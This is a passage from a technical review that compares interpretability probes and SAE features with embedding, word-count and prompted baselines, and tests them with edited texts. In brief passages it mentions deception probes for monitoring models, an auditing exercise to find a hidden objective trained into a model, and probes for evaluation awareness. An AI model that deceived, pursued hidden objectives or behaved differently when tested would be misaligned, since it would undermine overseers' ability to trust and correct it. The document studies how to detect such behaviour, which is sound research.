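Here $h_t$ is the activation vector of token $t$. The learned vector $q$ determines the weight $a_t$ of each token, and the learned vector $v$ turns each token's activations into a score. With this option available, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%, because much of their apparent advantage had come from using the whole text. Tillman and Mossing found that max-pooling made SAE probes worse on film reviews, probably because the last token already held most of the information about sentiment and the other tokens added noise.

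The type of shift also matters. In Tillman and Mossing's experiments, pooled SAE probes fell behind when the data changed from English to other languages, but the methods performed more similarly when it changed from single messages to conversations. This fits the failure of the "living room" feature in French. A feature tied to particular English words will work less well on translated text, but may work well in a new format if the words stay the same.

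Some of the differences come from how the studies measure performance. Heindrich and colleagues report accuracy, which depends on a fixed threshold between yes and no, so a general rise in scores can sharply reduce accuracy without affecting AUROC. For one language model that Mishra and colleagues studied, the best threshold varied from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style of writing. Part of the uneven transfer in the answerability study could therefore be due to thresholds rather than a loss of the underlying signal.

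## Comparisons with embedding and word-count baselines

A probe that detects medical advice with an AUROC of 0.95 may do no better than a keyword filter. Researchers check this by comparing the probe with a baseline, a simpler method that does the same task without the studied model's activations. If the baseline does as well, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the activations contributed anything.

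When a baseline does worse, missing information isn't the reason. The model computes its activations $h$ from the text $x$ and its own fixed weights, so $h$ can't reveal more about a property $y$ of the text than the text itself does:

$$I(y;h) \le I(y;x)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Activations can only make the information easier to use, so that a linear classifier can use it after a few hundred examples. An embedding model is also a neural network that processes text, so its output may be just as easy to use.

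### Four ways to do without a probe

The simplest rival compares the text with the concept's name. An embedding model turns the message about the clinic lift into a vector $e(x)$ and the name "chronic illness" into a vector $e(c)$. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{score}(x,c) = \frac{e(x)\cdot e(c)}{\lVert e(x)\rVert\,\lVert e(c)\rVert}$$

Repeating this for every name in the library ranks the concepts for the message without using labelled examples. The method has weaknesses. A name like "deception" doesn't include a definition, a text about several subjects gets one blended vector, and some names may score fairly high against almost any text.

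With labelled examples, a researcher can instead train a logistic regression on $e(x)$. This is a linear probe, except that the vector comes from a general-purpose embedding model rather than the model under study.

A word-count classifier needs no neural network. It usually gives each word $w$ in a text a weight known as TF-IDF:

$$\text{weight}(w,x) = \text{tf}(w,x)\cdot\log\frac{N}{\text{df}(w)}$$

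The first factor is the number of times the word occurs in the text. The second gives common words little weight, where $N$ is the number of training texts and $\text{df}(w)$ is the number that contain the word. A logistic regression then learns how strongly each word indicates the concept. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, also counted sequences of three to five characters, so "poison" and "poisoning" share some features.

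The last rival is to ask a language model whether the concept is present. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, turned the answer into a score by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible replies:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}$$

If researchers ask the studied model about a concept, its answer also depends on its activations, so they are comparing two ways of getting information out of the same model. The baseline is purely text-based only if they ask a different model. Either way, they need a separate question for each concept, as with prompted probes.

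### Conditions for a fair comparison

For a fair comparison, the probe and the baseline need the same training texts and labels, and about the same amount of tuning. Researchers can improve a probe by trying every layer, several ways of combining tokens and several wordings of a prompt. If they compare the best of fifty probes with one embedding classifier at its default settings, the probe will probably score higher even if activations offer no advantage. They should make all these choices on validation data.

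Researchers comparing a probe with a baseline need to run both on the same shifted test set. A probe whose AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.80 on court judgments looks unreliable, but an embedding classifier might fall to 0.65 on the same judgments.

The comparison should also be paired. Two methods that score the same texts tend to find the same texts difficult, so the difference between them is less uncertain than their separate margins of error suggest. If the two AUROCs have standard errors $s_A$ and $s_B$, and the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then

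$$s_{A-B} = \sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\,s_A s_B}$$

If the probe's and the baseline's AUROCs each have a standard error of 0.01 and their correlation is 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.006, compared with 0.014 if one ignores the pairing. A difference of 0.02 would be convincing if one accounts for the pairing but inconclusive otherwise. Researchers often draw texts at random with replacement, recompute both AUROCs on the same draw, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the difference varies.

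A tool that lists concepts should be compared with the baseline on precision at $k$ as well as AUROC. Both methods should list concepts for the same texts, and someone who doesn't know which method chose which names should check the lists.

A more direct test is to train one classifier on the embedding alone and another on both the embedding and the activations. If the second does no better on held-out texts, the activations add nothing that this type of classifier can use.

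### Labels that favour text-based methods

Automatic labels can bias the comparison in favour of embedding baselines. The Atlas annotator works from text embeddings, so a classifier trained on similar embeddings could reproduce the annotator's mistakes, and a test against Atlas labels would count those mistakes as correct.

Suppose the labels are wrong on 10% of texts. An embedding classifier matches 98% of the labels, whether or not they are correct. A probe gives the true answer on 94% of texts, and its errors are unrelated to the label errors.

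| Method | Agreement with the labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding classifier | 98% | 88% |
| Probe | 85% | 94% |

The better detector appears to be 13 percentage points worse. The opposite bias is also possible if the studied model produced the labels, because a probe on its activations could reproduce the model's mistakes.

An LLM judge that receives only the text can also count a probe's correct response as a false alarm. This will happen if a deception probe detects that a model is preparing to mislead someone before anything misleading appears in the text. Abdelwahab and colleagues reject monitoring a model with a prompted classifier partly because it can infer the model's thoughts only from its language. But the labels for their own probes came from such a classifier, so their test scores can only measure agreement with a judgement of the text.

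### Company reports

Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand compared probes with all three kinds of trained or prompted method on human-labelled data. The data contained 2,000 sentences for each of three concepts used to rate companies: environmental, social and governance content. Three experts labelled every sentence. Some sentences were included because they contained a relevant keyword, but a keyword didn't guarantee a positive label, since "green" may describe a traffic light.

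The team trained probes on four language models. For each probe, they fitted a classifier to nearly every layer and a second classifier to combine the results. They also extracted concept vectors with the Recursive Feature Machine, an algorithm that trains a more complex predictor on the activations and finds the directions that most affect its output. The embedding classifier used Qwen-3-Embedding-8B, which is related to two of the four models. All of these methods received the sentence and a prompt about the concept, so the probes resembled the prompted probes of Tillman and Mossing.

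The table gives accuracy followed by AUROC. For the methods that used the four language models, it shows the best result on each measure.

| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.951 / 0.985 | 0.922 / 0.976 | 0.863 / 0.913 |
| Embedding classifier | 0.943 / 0.981 | 0.925 / 0.977 | 0.836 / 0.918 |
| First concept vector | 0.936 / 0.984 | 0.868 / 0.943 | 0.846 / 0.877 |
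| TF-IDF classifier | 0.883 / 0.954 | 0.865 / 0.943 | 0.856 / 0.894 |
| Model's own answer | 0.930 / 0.980 | 0.836 / 0.937 | 0.842 / 0.861 |

The probes and the embedding classifier had almost the same AUROC, with the embedding classifier slightly ahead on two of the three concepts. The probes' clearest advantage was in accuracy on governance, where another way of combining tokens raised the best probe's accuracy to 0.864, 2.8 points above the embedding classifier.

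That advantage may come from the threshold rather than from better separation of positive and negative sentences. Only 27% of the governance sentences were positive, and Hazenoot and colleagues trained the embedding classifier with balanced class weights, which made each positive sentence count 2.7 times as much as each negative one. They describe no such weighting for the probes. This weighting makes a classifier predict positive more often, which usually lowers accuracy when most sentences are negative. The TF-IDF classifier also had higher governance accuracy than the embedding classifier despite a lower AUROC, which would be expected if the embedding classifier's threshold was badly placed.

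The team also tried more versions of the probes than of the embedding classifier. The best probe result was the highest of 12, from four models and three ways of combining tokens. Before that, the team had compared between two and nine prompts for each model and concept, partly on the same 2,000 sentences. For the embedding classifier, they chose among six settings of one parameter, also on the test folds. If 12 equally good probes had independent errors of the size reported for governance, the best would appear about 1.3 points better than it was. The real bias from choosing among the 12 is probably smaller, because they all scored the same sentences. The team ran paired tests against concept vectors and the models' own answers, but not against the embedding classifier.

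*Measuring ESG Content in Financial Text with Frozen LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, 2026), an earlier bachelor's thesis, shows how much such choices can matter. It used the same data and nearly the same design as the later paper. The embedding classifier's accuracy on governance was the same in both, but the best probe scored 0.876 in the thesis and 0.864 in the paper. The best concept vector fell from 0.866 to 0.846, which cut its lead over the embedding classifier from three percentage points to one. The paper set the concept vectors' thresholds on validation data, and reports that setting them on the test data would have raised accuracy by an average of 1.3 points.

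Probes trained and tested on the same sentences as the concept vectors beat the models' own answers for every model and concept, by an average of 6.1 points of accuracy and 0.046 AUROC. Hazenoot and colleagues take this as a sign that activations contain information that the models do not express. But the probes had learned from 1,000 labelled sentences how the experts classified them, while the models had only a prompt. Word-count classifiers trained on labels also beat every model's answers on social and governance content, by both measures. Much of the gap could therefore come from the labels. With only 100 labelled sentences, the probes matched the models' own accuracy in eight of the 12 combinations of model and concept.

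The probes' advantage also depends heavily on how good the word-count baseline is. On governance, the best probe had an F1 of 0.733, compared with 0.128 for a list of 16 keywords, but the probes beat the TF-IDF classifier by less than one point in accuracy. On environmental and social content, they beat it by about six or seven points.

### Harmful requests that share words with harmless ones

Word counts do badly when the same words appear with and without the concept. XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, pairs harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process with harmful ones such as how to kill a person. Tsatsos trained probes on four language models to separate the two kinds, and tested each probe on types of prompt absent from its training data.

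The probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931. The best word- or character-based classifier reached 0.728, even though Tsatsos gave this baseline an advantage by picking the best of four versions on test results. Prompt length alone scored 0.508, close to chance. The probes outperformed these baselines in every test fold for every model.

Tsatsos then applied the same classifiers to prompts from another source, OR-Bench, which includes toxic requests and harmless ones that sound alarming.

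| Detector | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Character counts | 0.728 | 0.640 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 |

Every probe's score fell more than the character-count baseline's did, though only slightly more for the largest model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's lead over the baseline shrank from 0.18 to 0.03. A probe's lead on one dataset is therefore a poor predictor of its lead on another, even when both contain harmless prompts with alarming words.

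At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming ones, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Toxic prompts make up about a quarter of this collection, so these rates imply that 40% to 58% of the flagged prompts were toxic. The label "harmful request" would therefore be wrong for about half of the prompts flagged. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

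The baseline here, a word-count classifier, is weaker than the one in the company-report study. It has little chance to learn which combinations of words matter from only 450 training prompts, whereas an embedding model has already learned from a large amount of text that a Python process is software. Tsatsos did not test an embedding classifier, so the probes' lead over word counts shows that context helps, but not that it has to come from the studied model. Tsatsos also cites a result less favourable to probes from Wang and colleagues, who found that word counts matched probes for malicious inputs and that both failed on new kinds of data.

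### Ambition without context

A word-count baseline can also be built from the studied model's own parts. Before the first layer, a language model looks up a fixed vector $E_t$ for each token $t$, regardless of the tokens around it. Researchers call this stage layer 0. Averaging these vectors over a text of $n$ tokens and applying a linear probe gives

$$w\cdot\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_{t_i}\right)+b \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w\cdot E_{t_i}\right)+b$$

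Each token adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever its position, so the probe is a kind of word-count classifier. It gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score.

Abdelwahab and colleagues found that such a probe detected ambition in Llama-3-8B with 87% accuracy. Probes on the last token's vector reached 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32. Guessing would give 50%, so most of the improvement over chance was available before the model did any contextual processing, although the layer 32 probe made over a third fewer errors than the first probe.

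The matched templates did not prevent this, because a language model asked to write about ambition will still use words associated with ambition. In one pair, one character aims to reach a million followers, while the other needs the followers to see something. A classifier can do fairly well by counting words such as "aim", "reach" and "million".

Abdelwahab and colleagues argue that averaging works only for short texts. They ran their probes on 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences expressed ambition. The score from each new word's vector rose during those sentences and fell afterwards, while the score from a running average of all vectors so far did not show this pattern. They conclude that the model's computation is necessary for longer texts.

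The experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion. The plotted running average used vectors from layer 13, which already include context, so it failed because it covered too much text. A fairer word-count baseline would average the layer-0 vectors over only the latest sentence. The earlier 20 sentences would not affect it, and it might track the concept nearly as well as it did in the short texts.

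### Raw coordinates against trained features

Some baselines test whether an interpretability method improves on the activations it starts from. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) makes this comparison for SAE features from three small language models, using three sets of labelled texts that cover emotions, news topics and film reviews.

For each class, such as an emotion, they searched an SAE's 1,024 features for the one that best separated that class from the others in 600 texts. They then measured that feature's AUROC on 1,200 other texts. They ran the same search on raw coordinates, which are the individual numbers in the model's final activation vector after a fixed rotation. Raw coordinates require no SAE training, and there is no particular reason to expect one to represent a single concept.

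The raw coordinates did better in all 18 settings, by between 0.0002 and 0.1838 AUROC. The settings are not independent, because each of nine raw scores was compared with SAEs at two levels of sparsity. The two searches also had different numbers of candidates. These SAEs were far smaller than those that supply most concept libraries, and Xiao and Wilson fitted each one to only 2,400 texts. The result agrees with the experiments of Kantamneni and colleagues, in which SAE probes performed weakly, but it doesn't establish how well large SAEs would do.

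Both sides of this comparison use activations from the same model, so it doesn't test whether text alone would have been enough. It does weaken the argument that an SAE feature can be named after a concept because it separates labelled examples well. An arbitrary coordinate may separate them better, and few people would call that coordinate "joy" for that reason.

### Searching by meaning

Searching an archive for texts with a given property is closer to what users do with a concept library. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran documents through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded each SAE feature's highest value in each document. They used about 61,500 automatic feature names to find the features relevant to a query, then ranked the documents by those features. On searches for properties such as tone, this method matched or beat general-purpose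 embeddings and BM25, a standard word-count ranking. A language model judged relevance.

This search test is some of the better evidence that automatic names are reliable, because the method relies on them to choose the right features. A general-purpose embedding mixes tone with subject matter, so a search for sarcastic texts may return texts about sarcasm. But several features can contribute to one search, so a few wrong names may do little harm, whereas each wrong name in a list of five for one text is an error.

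The names were also less exact when Jiang and colleagues used them to describe known differences between datasets. GPT-5 scored the five leading features against the true difference, with 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for tones. When the true difference was an organised tone, one leading feature's name referred to transitions between questions and answers in educational content. For their later comparisons, they rewrote the names of the top 200 features to reduce the effect of bad names.

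They also compared the SAE method with a language model by hiding ten texts with unusual combinations of properties, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 others. The SAE method recovered the combinations. The language model, given the whole collection, found them only some of the time, and its answers changed when the texts were shuffled. In a separate task, describing differences between datasets with language models alone cost two to eight times as much as with the SAE method.

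None of this requires activations from the model that wrote the texts, and Jiang and colleagues present the method as a way to study data. Even an embedding model can provide a named list of concepts. In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, Shin and Kim (2026) trained an SAE on the output of an embedding model called E5 and had GPT-4o-mini name its features, producing names as specific as "Rhyme Scheme" and "Critical Reception of Media". There were familiar naming problems too, such as one feature that responded to Ajax the football club, Ajax the ship and Ajax the Greek hero. Shin and Kim give examples rather than a measured comparison, but their method would be a useful baseline for Jiang and colleagues' tool. If it performed equally well, the benefit would come from having separate named features rather than from reading a language model's activations.

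Making an embedding sparse can lose information. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) compares original embeddings with SAE versions of them on six collections of medical texts. With Gemini embeddings and 64 active features, the original embedding scored higher on five collections and the SAE version on one. On NFCorpus, for instance, the retrieval score was 42.2 for the original and 33.0 for the SAE version.

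Semantic search, which ranks texts by the similarity of their embeddings to a query, was also a good baseline in an auditing exercise at Anthropic, according to an online comment by Sam Marks, one of the researchers involved. He gives no figures. Teams of researchers had to discover a hidden objective that their colleagues had trained into a model, and SAEs had looked useful for the task. Marks takes the result mainly as a sign that training data are easier to understand without interpretability methods than the team had realised, and that such methods have an advantage on fewer tasks than he had thought.

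Marks also argues that a linear probe should itself usually count as a baseline. In his view, someone who uses a probe only to classify texts, without using the direction it found, hasn't interpreted anything. On that definition, a probe outperforming an SAE is evidence against interpretability methods, but a probe doing worse than word counts shows only that the probe is a poor classifier.

### When equal accuracy is good enough

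A developer may still prefer a probe that takes less computation than its alternatives, even if it is no more accurate. When a model is already processing a message, running 10,000 linear probes on vectors of 4,096 numbers adds about 41 million multiplications. An embedding model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion operations per token, or about 3 trillion for a 200-token message.

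This saving depends on whether a language model is already running on the text. An analyst measuring the content of company reports would have to run one for either method. A smaller embedding model would reduce the saving, and a word-count classifier needs even less compute. Text-based detectors also keep working unchanged when a developer replaces the monitored model. Tsatsos found that probes transferred quite well to newer versions of the same model, with AUROC on XSTest changing by between −0.011 and +0.027. However, on one type of successor, the share of harmless prompts that sound alarming and were flagged by the probes rose from 29–42% to 38–68%.

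To support the argument from cost, a developer would have to report the full cost of each method at the same precision, including collecting labels, retraining after model updates and handling false alarms. At 10,000 false alarms a day, people's time could easily cost more than computing.

Another defence of probes is that they measure the model's state, while a text classifier measures only the text. If so, accuracy on labelled texts is the wrong test. A commenter in the same discussion as Marks gives the example of a model whose concept of harmful intent differs slightly from a benchmark's. A probe for the model's concept would score worse on the benchmark but might better predict the model's behaviour. The commenter suggests testing whether features predict what the model does later, such as refusing a request after reading part of it.

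Such a test needs labels taken from behaviour, and it still needs a text baseline because alarming words also predict refusals. Researchers would have to train a text classifier on the same refusals and show that the probe does better on new prompts. The most informative cases have the same text but different behaviour, for example when two versions of a model receive the same prompt and only one refuses. A classifier that receives only the prompt must give both cases the same score.

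The rise in flagged prompts that Tsatsos observed meets part of this condition. The prompts were identical, so the change in scores reflects something about the models. But Tsatsos did not measure how the models handled the requests, so the change could be a general shift in scores unrelated to how each model treats the requests.

Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases where people cannot collect data that isolate what they want to detect. His example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies and partly relies on gender. His team removed its gender-related features without needing labelled examples of gender. This use depends on people interpreting the features correctly, since removing a misinterpreted feature could leave the bias in place.

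A word-level method, deleting gendered words from the biographies, did well here too. Marks agrees that the task was easier than he had expected and is less confident that his method will work on harder ones, but he still argues that few other techniques could work without the missing data. Another participant doubts that the situation will arise often, because a team willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could collect the data instead.

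## Tests with edited and purpose-written texts

A researcher can test whether a probe for "surgeon" partly responds to gender by changing the first name and pronouns in a surgeon's biography and checking whether the probe's score changes. If the edit altered nothing else, any change in the score comes from gender. A new set of biographies gives weaker evidence because it differs from the old set in many ways.

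An example in *Decodability Is Not Validity* shows that even a perfect result on every test set would not be enough. Let $T$ be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it. Let $N$ record the opinion of the food in the same way. Now compare two scores:

$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

Under $s_2$, every review that praises the service scores at least 1, and every other review scores at most $\alpha$. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1 on any mixture of reviews, even one in which everybody who liked the food disliked the service. But rewriting a review's remarks about the food changes $s_2$ by $\alpha$ and doesn't change $s_1$.

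When a tool compares concepts, this hidden dependence can lift a wrong label above correct ones, as unequal offsets do.

### Edited reviews and biographies

In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Ayal Klein tested probes on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, for this kind of dependence. Each of the four settings paired one concept with one named nuisance attribute. Klein resampled the training texts so that the two agreed in 50% (no correlation), 70% or 90% of them. For each setting and model, Klein fitted 70 ordinary linear probes, using seven layers and ten fitting procedures.

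Crowd workers had already edited the restaurant reviews to change the opinion of one aspect of the meal. A language model edited the other texts. It swapped the gender in biographies, and in product reviews it added or removed negation ("doesn't work" became "fails") or references to the writer ("Would recommend" became "I would recommend").

Two LLM judges then compared each edited text with its original, without knowing which was which or what the edit was for. Klein kept a pair only if both judges found that the concept was unchanged, the meaning had not changed in any other major way and the text was still fluent. Both also had to agree that the nuisance had changed, except in the product reviews, where Klein checked this with a word list. As a control, Klein made placebo edits that replaced neutral words with synonyms.

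The measure of nuisance sensitivity is

$$\text{CF}_N = \frac{\text{mean change in score when only } N \text{ changes}}{\text{mean score with the concept} - \text{mean score without it}}$$

A value of 0 means the edits cause no net change in the score, and a value of 1 means they move it as far as a change in the concept itself. The table gives the range among probes trained at 90% agreement whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

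| Concept | Nuisance attribute | Edits kept | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service | Opinion of food | 86 of 210 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,451 of 1,561 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 834 of 1,427 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative product review | First person | 736 of 1,083 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

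Rewriting only the remarks about food moved the "service" score of the worst of these restaurant probes 83% of the way to the opposite verdict. Placebo edits typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06. The best restaurant probe on Qwen had an AUROC of 0.966, but probes about as good had AUROCs of only 0.44 to 0.69 on reviews whose opinions of food and service differed. These probes would mislabel many reviews in a collection full of such reviews.

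AUROC did not show which probes had the problem, since its rank correlation with nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings. Checking that a probe responds to its own concept did not show this either. The most accurate restaurant probes all responded strongly when an edit changed the opinion of service, with shifts of 0.84 to 1.19, but their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

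### What causes the dependence, and what reduces it

The two sets of product reviews help to separate the effect of the training sample from the effect of ordinary language. Negation appears in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person wording is about equally common in both. When Klein made each feature agree with the concept in 90% of the training texts, the typical sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. The first-person result shows that a probe can come to depend on a feature that is linked to the concept only in the training sample.

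Training on uncorrelated texts removed most of the effect. For biographies and product reviews, the net shift among the most accurate probes stayed within 0.08 of zero. For restaurant reviews on Qwen, it was still between 0.02 and 0.28. These net figures understate how much individual scores moved, because increases in some reviews cancelled decreases in others. The typical absolute change was 0.25, compared with 0.06 for placebo edits, which were also smaller. Part of the cause may be the model itself, whose directions for opinions of service and of food had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, so a probe that follows one will partly follow the other.

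Developers often cannot resample their training data, so Klein also tested ways of choosing a better probe. The usual way is to take the one with the highest AUROC on development data. An alternative is to take the one with the highest AUROC on texts where concept and nuisance disagree, which requires labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. Klein also added probes from which a projection had erased the nuisance's direction as far as the training sample revealed it. These are the resulting sensitivities for Qwen after training at 90% agreement:

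| Nuisance attribute | Highest AUROC | Highest AUROC where the two disagree | Same rule, with erased probes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| First person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The method in the last column lowered AUROC by at most 0.007 on average, and Gemma showed the same pattern. Sensitivity fell, but 0.34 is still high. The method also works only for a nuisance that somebody has thought of and labelled, so a probe that passed the test for food could still be responding to the length of the review.

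Nobody can list every irrelevant feature that might affect each probe in a library of 10,000 concepts. But an auditor can use the same edited texts to test all the probes, because each pair of original and edited texts gives every probe a before-and-after score. For example, rewriting 200 messages as legal prose would show which probes in the library respond to formal language.

### When an edit changes too much

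The method requires edits that change only one attribute, and some attributes are hard to change alone. Klein also tried the method on toxic comments, swapping mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people for mentions of Christians or straight people. The judges accepted only 13% of these swaps, and 29% of swaps in the other direction. In a comment about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple, for example, changing the group also changes the accusation. Klein therefore kept these results out of the main comparison.

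On restaurant reviews, where people had labelled both versions, filtering raised the share of pairs that were correct by the human labels from 83% to 94%, but the judges also rejected half of the correct edits. Klein also planted errors in edits that the judges had accepted. At most 10% of reversed opinions passed both judges, but 52% to 88% of small factual changes did. Two other language models read 100 of the accepted product-review edits and judged 12% to 22% of the negation edits to be wrong. Many of these had weakened the opinion, as when "one-of-a-kind" became "not ordinary".

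Klein's choice of which edits to keep hardly changed the ranking of probes by sensitivity, but it did change the size of the effect, at least for restaurant reviews. Across both models, the effects for the most accurate probes ranged from 0.41 to 1.15 on all the human edits and from 0.26 to 0.89 on the accepted ones. The figures are therefore better for comparing probes than for measuring exactly how much of a "service" score is about food. They also come only from linear probes on two models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Klein did not test SAE features.

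### Editing the texts that build a probe

Researchers can apply the same idea to the texts they use to build a probe. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, did this for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The usual probe is the average activation on prompts that announce a test, minus the average on prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and used them all with the same tasks. Pairing each test version with each ordinary-use version gave 36 directions per model, any of which could equally be labelled "evaluation awareness".

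Two directions built with the same wording but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. When the wording differed, the cosine averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The wording also affected how the score changed with model size. Across four sizes of Qwen model, the score rose with size under 21 of the wordings and fell under 15. Changing only the description of ordinary use could shift the correlation between score and size from 0.94 to −0.82. Two published studies had reported conflicting trends, and both results fall within the range Noël obtained from one design.

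Noël estimates that differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in the score. Adding more test questions would barely help, because different wordings rank the models differently. Noël calculates that a fair comparison needs about nine wordings if models differ as much as published results imply, while current practice uses one. These figures come from four related models. Results from two other model families showed the same overall pattern with different numbers.

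The test data also had a confound, because the "test" examples were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "ordinary use" examples were real user requests. A word-count classifier trained on them separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël then built directions with the same procedure but randomly flipped the labels that give a direction its meaning. These directions still reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores for the same models, partly because the published measure uses the best layer and ignores the direction's sign.

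These results do not show that models lack a representation of being tested, and Noël does not claim that they do. A developer who labels concepts automatically and generates each concept's examples from a single prompt, as Abdelwahab and colleagues did, also gets one of many possible directions. Repeating this with a few different prompts would show how much the directions differ.

### Deliberately misaligned image probes

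In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how accurate an image probe can be when none of its training images contain its concept. They used ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and 148 kinds of object. For "horse", they first trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then collected 50 images that this probe had wrongly flagged as containing horses, typically scenes where horses might appear, and used them as the "horse" examples to train a new probe.

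On balanced test images, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the misaligned ones 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. Scenery and other associated features can therefore produce most of the accuracy that people take as evidence of a good concept probe.

The two directions for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the accuracy of ordinary probes comes from these associated features. The accuracy result is better evidence for this than the cosine similarity, because the false positives were images that scored high on the ordinary probe. A new probe trained to pick them out would point partly in the same direction whatever the ordinary probe had learned.

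They propose three measures that examine this more directly. Hard accuracy is accuracy after replacing each test image's background with a random one that lacks the concept. A segmentation score gives the share of the evidence for a concept that comes from the part of the image where the object is. Augmentation robustness measures how little the score moves under changes that should not matter, such as flipping the image:

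$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|v\cdot\Delta z_i|}{\lVert\Delta z_i\rVert}$$

Here $v$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and $\Delta z_i$ is the change in image $i$'s activations.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Trained on outlines of the object | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
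| Ordinary, ignoring position | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Trained on outlines, ignoring position | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.99 |

The probe with the highest ordinary accuracy was one of those that lost most when the background changed. But even the best hard accuracy was only 0.61, and some of the loss may have causes other than reliance on scenery. A horse pasted into an unrelated scene is an odd image, and the classifier's activations may carry less information about it. A random direction in a space with so many dimensions would also have a robustness score close to 1, so the score is useful only alongside evidence that the probe detects something.

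Heat maps of the image regions that probes relied on showed that several probes for "building" responded to the upper corners of the picture, probably because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Nobody had thought to test for this dependence. Such maps can help researchers choose which nuisance feature to edit next.

### Writing new texts for an SAE feature

In the tests by He and colleagues, SAE features often failed to fire on texts written to fit their descriptions. Such a failure may mean that the description is wrong or that the feature misses cases it should cover. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, removed this ambiguity by not using descriptions. They gave a language model 15 snippets that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new snippets that activate it.

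In an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, most of the tested features scored well. But of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Human raters checked 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature, mixed with genuine examples and texts for unrelated features. They rated 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, close to the 83% for genuine examples, so the failures were mostly due to the features rather than the texts.

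Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. These averages are probably too high for both sizes, because Tian and colleagues tested only features that were fairly common and still fired on a short excerpt. About a fifth of the features in the million-feature SAE met both conditions.

In early trials, adding an automatic description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think the descriptions were sometimes too general. This suggests that poor descriptions explain part of the low activation rates He and colleagues found.

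A feature with low sensitivity misses many cases of its concept but may still fire only on that concept, so its label can be correct when it is printed. However, the label's absence from a list is only weak evidence that the concept is absent from the text.

### Paraphrases

A stricter test changes a text's wording but keeps its meaning. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number $k$ of the highest-scoring features for each input and set the rest to zero. They measured how often each feature stayed active when a text that activated it was paraphrased.

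In SAEs for GPT-2, a small early model, the average for rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585 as the researchers increased both the SAE's size and $k$. The average for common features fell only from 0.998 to 0.956. The gap between the two groups is partly due to the definition of "common". These features are active on at least half of all inputs, so they would often stay active even on an unrelated text.

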